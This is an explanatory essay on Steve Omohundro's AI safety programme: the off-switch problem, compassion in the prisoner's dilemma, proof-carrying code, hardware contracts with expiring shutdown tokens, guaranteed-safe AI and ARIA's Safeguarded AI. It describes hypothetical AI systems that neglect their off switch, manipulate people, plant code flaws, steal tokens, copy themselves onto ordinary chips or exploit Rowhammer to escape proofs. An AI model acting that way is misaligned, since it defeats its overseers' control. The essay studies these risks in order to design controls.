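But a robot that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep the button working. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, requires that the AI want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself. Suppose maintaining the switch means one fewer win a year. The robot expects 4,500 wins without a switch and 4,491 with one, so it skips the maintenance. It would also have no reason to build a switch into a successor, and System 1's whole job is to design successors.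 The minus sign in the formula is another problem, because it makes the offset larger when the prospects under *U*ᵧ look worse. According to LessWrong, this version is now thought to be flawed because of an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Soares and his co-authors concluded that no proposal had yet been shown to meet all their requirements, and left the problem "wide-open".

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, take the opposite approach and propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. The chess robot with too large a bonus is a rough version of this, and it illustrates the worry that the system will manipulate people into pressing the button. They argue that their design can overcome this problem and would also serve as a trip wire, because a system that became dangerously capable would use its new abilities to get itself switched off, and its owners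 would notice. Even if that works, the system would need some other reason to do anything useful first.

In a later post on Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro wrote that he had seen no evidence that aligning goals with human values is extremely hard. But he added that simple proposals tend to create complex incentives that lead back to the same kinds of behaviour. The shutdown bonus is a good example of such a proposal.

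### Compassionate intelligence

Omohundro's talk at the Melbourne Summit, "The Emerging Global Mind, Cooperation, and Compassion", is the best guide to what he meant by "compassionate intelligence" in the conversations with Ford.

In *Emerging global mind*, the slides for that talk, Omohundro (2011) argued that evolution has a direction. Free molecules came together in compartments, single cells in bodies, and individuals in colonies, because the parts did better together than alone. But at every level, parts can also gain by cheating. Worker bees lay their own eggs, cancer cells multiply at the body's expense, and people send spam. Cooperation survives because something limits cheating, such as kinship, reputation, immune systems, courts, or the punishment of those who fail to punish cheats.

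Omohundro explained compassion through a version of what biologists call the Baldwin effect. If every generation has to learn the same useful behaviour, natural selection favours those that learn it easily, until they are born with it. In his cooperative version, a group shapes its members until they hold the group's goals as their own. On this view, human empathy is cooperation that no longer has to be enforced. He cited the movements against slavery and torture, and for women's and animal rights, as signs that empathy is still spreading.

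For a machine, the useful distinction is between cooperation that others enforce and cooperation that the machine itself wants. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of the temptation to cheat, illustrates this. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. A player who cares only about its own score always does better by cheating. But suppose a compassionate player gives the other's score three quarters of the weight of its own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 0.75 × 3, or 5.25, and cheating is worth 5. If the other player cheats, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating is worth 1.75. The compassionate player therefore cooperates whatever the other does, even if nobody is strong enough to punish it for cheating.

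That answers the worry that a machine would stop trading with people once it could rob them, but only if the machine has enough compassion. If a lone cheat stood to gain 50 instead of 5, the same player would cheat. Evolution can't be relied on to supply the right amount of compassion, since its checks developed among creatures that needed and could hurt one another. Omohundro seems to have agreed, because he wanted designers to build compassion in.

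It is less clear that human values could be written down. In April 2011 Omohundro told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in an interview for *H+ Magazine*, that trying to quantify qualities he thought precious, such as love, humour, music and curiosity, might destroy them, much as standardised tests had done to creativity in schools. Yet System 1 is supposed to help write a utility function for human values, which would quantify them. Goertzel suggested raising AIs within human culture so that they absorb its values as children do. Omohundro liked the idea, but worried that the machines would soon be developing too fast for human society to keep up. His own theory also implies that a rational agent would resist the changes in values that a child goes through as it grows up. An AI could therefore learn values this way only if its designers had made learning them one of its goals from the start.

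### A preference for going slowly

Goertzel had asked about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Omohundro disliked the phrase because he thought it presupposes that we know which "existence" is at risk. Once people can alter their genomes and bodies, he said, it will be much harder to tell when something precious has been lost. He thought the biggest danger was that technology would erode the qualities that matter most, as economic forces already create "soulless" institutions. This is a fair point about gradual change, but it doesn't apply to a machine that kills its owner to keep playing chess, a danger that also concerned him.

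In the July 2011 interview, Sander Olson of the website Next Big Future asked Omohundro whether AI would pass human ability in a sudden leap or gradually. Omohundro thought either was technically possible but that slower would be better, because people would need time to make moral choices, some of them irreversible. He also doubted that a crash programme like Apollo would suit AI, because the main problems of general AI were much less clearly defined than those of the Moon landing. He would rather fund a variety of approaches and compare them on the same sub-problems. When Olson asked what he would do with several billion dollars to bring AGI about rapidly, Omohundro said that speed wasn't the best initial goal and that he would fund a roadmap for bringing such systems safely into society.

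The "Sputnik moments" that Omohundro discussed with Ford in the Faraday cage probably belong here too. According to LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment*, Goertzel coined the term in a 2011 interview for a demonstration impressive enough to convince the public and investors that AGI is feasible. Goertzel hoped for one because it would bring in money. He and a co-author, Pitt, also expected progress afterwards to be too fast for regulation to catch up, and wanted more safety research done beforehand. Omohundro, who knew Goertzel, may well have used the phrase in the same sense, but he left no written explanation of it.

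### Rivals who skip the limited stage

A company or an army that follows Omohundro's plan has to spend time building machines that are weaker than they could be. A rival that goes straight to the unrestricted system may finish first, in which case the careful builder's proofs would protect nobody. *Artificial Superintelligence* warns that races between developers may lead them to cut corners on safety, whereas coordination could let them slow down when necessary. Omohundro knew about this pressure, and the abstract of his *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* begins with the military and economic forces driving the rapid development of autonomous systems.

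His answer, in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013), was to detect dangerous systems early, preferably before anyone deployed them, and stop them. He accepted that this suggested pervasive surveillance, but hoped that intelligent systems could soften it by watching for precisely specified kinds of dangerous behaviour while provably keeping everything else private. For a December 2012 keynote at Oxford, whose abstract Self-Aware Systems posted, he sorted bad agents into six classes, from poorly designed to sadistic. Agents whose only goal is to destroy are especially hard to bargain with.

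Omohundro had told Goertzel that protective systems must be strong enough to keep people safe without becoming a danger themselves. He therefore preferred an "ecosystem" of many AIs, each with limited matter and energy, to a single ruling AI whose design mistakes might quickly become irreversible. Small agents could still band together to overthrow this ecosystem, so he also wanted them to value cooperating within it.

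The trouble is that the global immune system won't exist while people are still building System 1, because System 1 helps to design it, and that is exactly when a rival would overtake them. Until it exists, the plan depends on ordinary politics. Omohundro was not very hopeful about that when he spoke to Faggella (2015) in *Designing AI Infrastructures that Sustain the Human Race*. He thought AI would be much harder to verify than nuclear weapons, which inspectors had helped to control, because writing an advanced system would take only a PC and a basement. He was too pessimistic, at least about the strongest systems. Training those has turned out to need enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a basement, although a finished model can run on far less.

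## How the plan became a programme of mathematical proof

In 2011, Omohundro wanted modest guarantees for his first limited systems. A program should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and improve itself only in specified ways. None of these guarantees involves human values, so they are much easier to state exactly than the goals of a later, freer system.

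He planned to establish them with formal methods, techniques for proving mathematically that a program or device meets a stated requirement. He had proved properties of programs since 1977, when he studied with John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (Omohundro, 2015), he wrote that an AI that learned morality from rewards might well be safe, but he couldn't see how anyone would become sure enough of its safety to deploy it. Intel had started formally verifying its chips after a division error in the Pentium cost it $475 million. Most of computing had not done the same, and he described the result as "seething messes at all levels".

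The obstacle was labour, because people had to write most of the proofs. Then AI systems began to find proofs themselves. In 2020 a system from OpenAI proved 56.5% of a set of theorems from the Metamath library, and in 2022 one from Meta proved 82.6%. Omohundro cited the Meta result in *Provably Safe AGI*, a talk at MIT in May 2023. That September he and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark published a manifesto, *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). They traced it partly to Omohundro's earlier paper on autonomous technology, in which he had thanked Adam Ford, among others, for discussing the issues with him.

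### A program that arrives with its proof

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into finding an algorithm, writing a specification of exactly what the program must or must not do, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI can do all of this except the specification. People keep control of that, and AI helps them notice what they have left out. The result is proof-carrying code, which is a program that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy the specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis.

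Suppose the owner of the chess robot wants a faster search program and asks a powerful AI that nobody trusts to write it. The program will keep a 1,000-slot table of positions it has already examined. The owner worries that the program might write past the end of the table, into memory that holds the routine for switching the robot off.

1. The owner writes the specification: every write goes to a slot numbered from 0 to 999.
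2. The AI writes the program, which turns each chess position into a large whole number *h* and stores it in slot *h* mod 1,000, the remainder on dividing *h* by 1,000.
3. The AI writes the proof. A remainder on division by 1,000 is at least 0 and less than 1,000. The program writes only to slots that it has computed in this way. Therefore every write goes to a slot from 0 to 999.
4. The robot's processor hands all this to a proof checker, a small program that tests every step mechanically. Each line must be an accepted axiom, a fact about this program's code, or a consequence of earlier lines under a permitted rule. The last line must be the owner's specification, applied to this program.
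5. If every line passes, the processor runs the program. If any line fails, it refuses.

Now suppose the AI tries to plant a flaw by dividing by 1,001 instead. About one position in a thousand will land in slot 1,000, just past the end of the table. A hundred random tests would miss this about nine times in ten. But the AI cannot write a valid proof, because it would have to derive "less than 1,000" from "less than 1,001", and no rule allows that. The checker would ignore any explanation the AI attached, however persuasive.

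### Why a short checker is enough

Finding a proof means searching through a huge number of candidates. If a proof has 40 symbols with two possible values each, there are 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. If the prover can split the problem into two halves of 20 symbols, it has to search only 2 × 2²⁰, or about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to be good at this kind of splitting. The checker only has to go through the finished proof once, without searching, and Metamath's checker does this in about 300 lines of Python.

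The owner therefore doesn't need to understand the program or the proof, but does need to trust the checker and the machine it runs on. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro, 2013) discusses a trick described by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix. A corrupted compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions, can insert a back door that doesn't appear in the readable code. A proof about the readable code would be correct, but the back door would still be there. Omohundro's remedy was to start from proof checkers, which are short enough for people to write and inspect directly on any kind of machine, and use them to verify everything built on top. This is the most convincing part of the programme, because it works however clever or hostile the prover is.

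Omohundro also changed what he required of the AI. In 2013 he still wanted a system to have both proven limits and the goal of obeying them. The goal alone was not enough, because the system might understand a rule differently than we do. The 2023 scheme is supposed to work "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that writes the proofs. That is attractive if nobody knows how to give a machine good values, but it gives up the safeguard of an AI that has the goal of obeying its limits.

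The claim that proof is the *only* path rests on an argument from Gödel's completeness theorem. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof shows that it avoids a forbidden state, there must be some way to reach that state, and a powerful AI may find it. This is correct about the computer as a mathematical object, but the proof for a safe computer might be a list of every state it can reach. A machine with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 64 billion states, so a perfectly safe system may have no proof that anyone could finish. The practical version of the idea is to build only systems that have short proofs. Omohundro argued for this in an online comment, proposing that people model their systems in a language such as Lean and design them so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break them.

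That probably rules out running large neural networks directly. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to use these networks to discover knowledge and then turn it into ordinary code that a checker can handle. They admitted that converting everything a network knows might require AGI, which could be too late. Tegmark was more hopeful in his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*. He conjectured that the share of its knowledge a network can export grows with its intelligence, since cats can't code and people can write down a modest part of what they know. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the same kind of proposal, argues that offering verified software *instead of* generally capable AI is uncompetitive. This seems right for now, because companies use language models largely to do things that nobody knows how to write as ordinary code.

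### From programs to machines

A proof about one program does not help if an attacker can run a different one. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want provably compliant hardware, such as a chip that runs only code with a valid proof. A provable contract governs how this hardware operates. The contract is a rule built into secure hardware that permits an action only when a checked proof shows that the action meets the specification. Other contracts would control how people change the rules, for example by a vote.

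Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AGI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Contracts in the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones could each stop the plan, so the group would have to defeat all of them.

A contract could also provide an off switch. The chip would need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens that soon expire, and whoever issued them could stop the AI by issuing no more. This avoids the problem of how much a shutdown should be worth to the chess robot, since the chip would stop regardless of what the robot wants. The robot would still have reason to steal tokens, persuade the issuer to supply more, or copy itself onto an ordinary chip. To prevent such copying, Tegmark and Omohundro want a legal mandate on every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware. Mathematical proof can't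 secure that mandate, which requires political action worldwide.

### Adding a model of the world

The proof about the table covers only the robot's own memory, but most of the harm people fear from AI happens after its output leaves the machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Omohundro co-wrote with sixteen others, adds a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier guarantees that the AI meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

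Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give. World models range from no model, through black-box simulators and causal models audited by experts, to models derived formally from physics. Verifiers have eleven levels, from improvised testing to a proof short enough for a person to read, and only the top three give the strong guarantees they want. Even those guarantees may only limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

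Their simplest calculation shows how quickly such a guarantee can weaken. Suppose someone proves that an AI stays safe for *n* steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that the AI stays safe in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. To keep it at 99% for 1,000 steps, the model's error rate has to be about one in 100,000.

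People are the hardest part to model. Designers can list everything a pedestrian might do and require the car to be safe in every case, rather than predict what the pedestrian will do. This removes the need for a theory of human behaviour but makes the car less useful. If the list includes jumping in front of the car at any moment, the car may not be able to drive at all.

### When the world differs from the model

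Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, but the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects this programme's demand for proof. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on that site, argues that it is probably impossible even in principle to prove that a superintelligence will behave well, because we might be wrong about how the world works.

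Its example is the Rowhammer attack on computer memory, in which a program changes a protected cell without writing to it by rapidly changing the cells on either side. In the chess example, the AI could write a program that uses only slots 0 to 999, passes the check, and then rapidly changes the slots at the edge until the memory beyond them changes too. The proof would still be correct, but only for an ideal memory chip.

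Omohundro discussed the same attack in the comments on *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a list of projects for the field. He suggested modelling the chip's electromagnetic and material physics, working out which access patterns cause problems, and translating software into equivalent programs that provably avoid them. For the most secure infrastructure, he wanted protection against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. Tegmark had likewise said in a December 2023 talk that "provable" should mean that physics makes the harm impossible.

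That goes beyond Omohundro's 2013 claim that physical systems "can only be constrained probabilistically", since a cosmic ray might flip a bit of memory. The 2013 claim was correct, though engineers can make such errors very rare by duplicating parts. The Univac I of the 1950s, for example, had two arithmetic units that checked each other. If each unit fails once in a million calculations and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in a trillion. But an attacker who can overheat the whole machine may make them fail together. The error rate ε in the formula has the same weakness, because an AI that gains from the model's mistakes will seek out situations where the model is wrong. So ε has to cover the worst situation the AI can bring about, which may be very different from the average one.

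Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is an advantage, since others can then attack the assumptions. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate world model must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's model might be in a form that people can't inspect, and some dangerous plans don't need much accuracy.

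Attackers can also attack the contract hardware itself. Tegmark and Omohundro would surround it with sensors for conditions such as heat, pressure and radiation, and have it erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it. They acknowledge that an enemy who only wants to cause disruption could trigger the erasure on purpose. Someone could also alter the chip at the factory, and the proof would then describe a different chip from the one the customer receives. Researchers have shown that a tiny capacitor could be hidden in a chip so that it charges whenever a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door.

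### Saying what counts as harm

Even with a perfect model, the designers would still have to decide what to prove. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, they would need a definition of harm and a way to trace the consequences of each piece of advice. They can substitute something easier to measure, but a strong optimiser may satisfy the substitute and still cause the harm. Omohundro had the same problem with the robot and the cash machine.

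Tegmark and Omohundro answer that even before anyone can specify "don't harm humans", it is worth proving requirements that are easier to specify. Their examples include a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Even these requirements leave gaps, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, and a synthesiser that blocks every virus on a list may still make a new one. Covering new viruses would require a model of what an unfamiliar sequence does in a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that such a model would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

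In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's projects, a commenter who had worked on cryptography doubted that anyone could formalise social systems and what people want from them, because philosophers have settled so little about human values. Omohundro replied that society could begin by formalising mechanisms such as voting and prediction markets, and leave the deeper philosophical questions for later. The commenter thought this much more feasible, but couldn't see how it was an alternative to pausing AI, since a correctly implemented voting system doesn't stop anyone from making a bioweapon. Omohundro answered that these modest goals were only for the first stage, and that he would welcome a pause if one were possible. He had signed the 2023 letter calling for one, but doubted that it had slowed anything down. The commenter still found his optimism hard to understand, even about the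 nearer goals, because cryptographers had taken decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler.

### What AI can now prove

According to Tegmark's 2025 talk, when people supplied both the code and the specification, AI succeeded in finding the proof 96% of the time by that November, up from 68% a year earlier. In the harder task, which he calls vericoding, the AI has to write both the code and the proof. It succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His group was also working to verify the messaging app Signal.

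AI has become much better at proof since then. In 2026, AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures, and Lean checked some of the proofs. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in 2024 that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs in about two years, which turned out to be a good forecast.

But a famous conjecture already has an exact specification that mathematicians agree on, whereas nobody has specified as exactly what it means for a drone to do no harm. A careless specification can also be easy to satisfy. The owner of the chess robot asked only that every write stay inside the table, so the AI could send a program that never writes anything, with a short, valid proof. Better theorem provers make this problem more pressing, because they will find a proof of whatever people ask for.

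Some recent work keeps the requirement narrow enough to state. Moon and Varshney (2026) treat the AI as a black box that might output anything, and use Dafny to prove that the software around it still enforces the limits on its actions.

### A British programme changes course

The largest test of the wider idea may be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set it up to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

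In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had dropped the plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, took over as director.

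In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. This is a substantial retreat from controlling powerful AI to protecting the things it might attack, although the second goal is better supported by evidence. In an earlier American project, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. Ammann also expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so part of the money goes to helping people write and audit them. She lists as unsolved the problem of how an outsider can know that a proof describes the system actually in use.

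In Goldhaber and Omohundro's optimistic scenario, groups train an AI in 2025 to rewrite the world's software with proofs, so that the software's vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". Ammann's 2026 plan starts from nearly the opposite observation, that AI writes software far faster than anyone can verify it.

### The lock nobody can pick

One of their projects was a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the shape of the key and check whether it is correct, and lockpickers exploit this. Omohundro suggested separating the two functions, so that a picker could learn nothing about the right key from the parts within reach. Even for a lock, commenters on the project list disagreed about the specification, including whether a key-shaped device with adjustable cuts would count as a pick.

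Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims, offered to bet against the lock. Omohundro said he wasn't into betting and was arguing only that such projects *should* happen. One of the paper's co-authors put up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. The co-author wins if somebody verifies a design and makes at least three copies by the end of 2026, and the lock then survives experts' attempts to pick it until the end of 2027. The co-author later put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.
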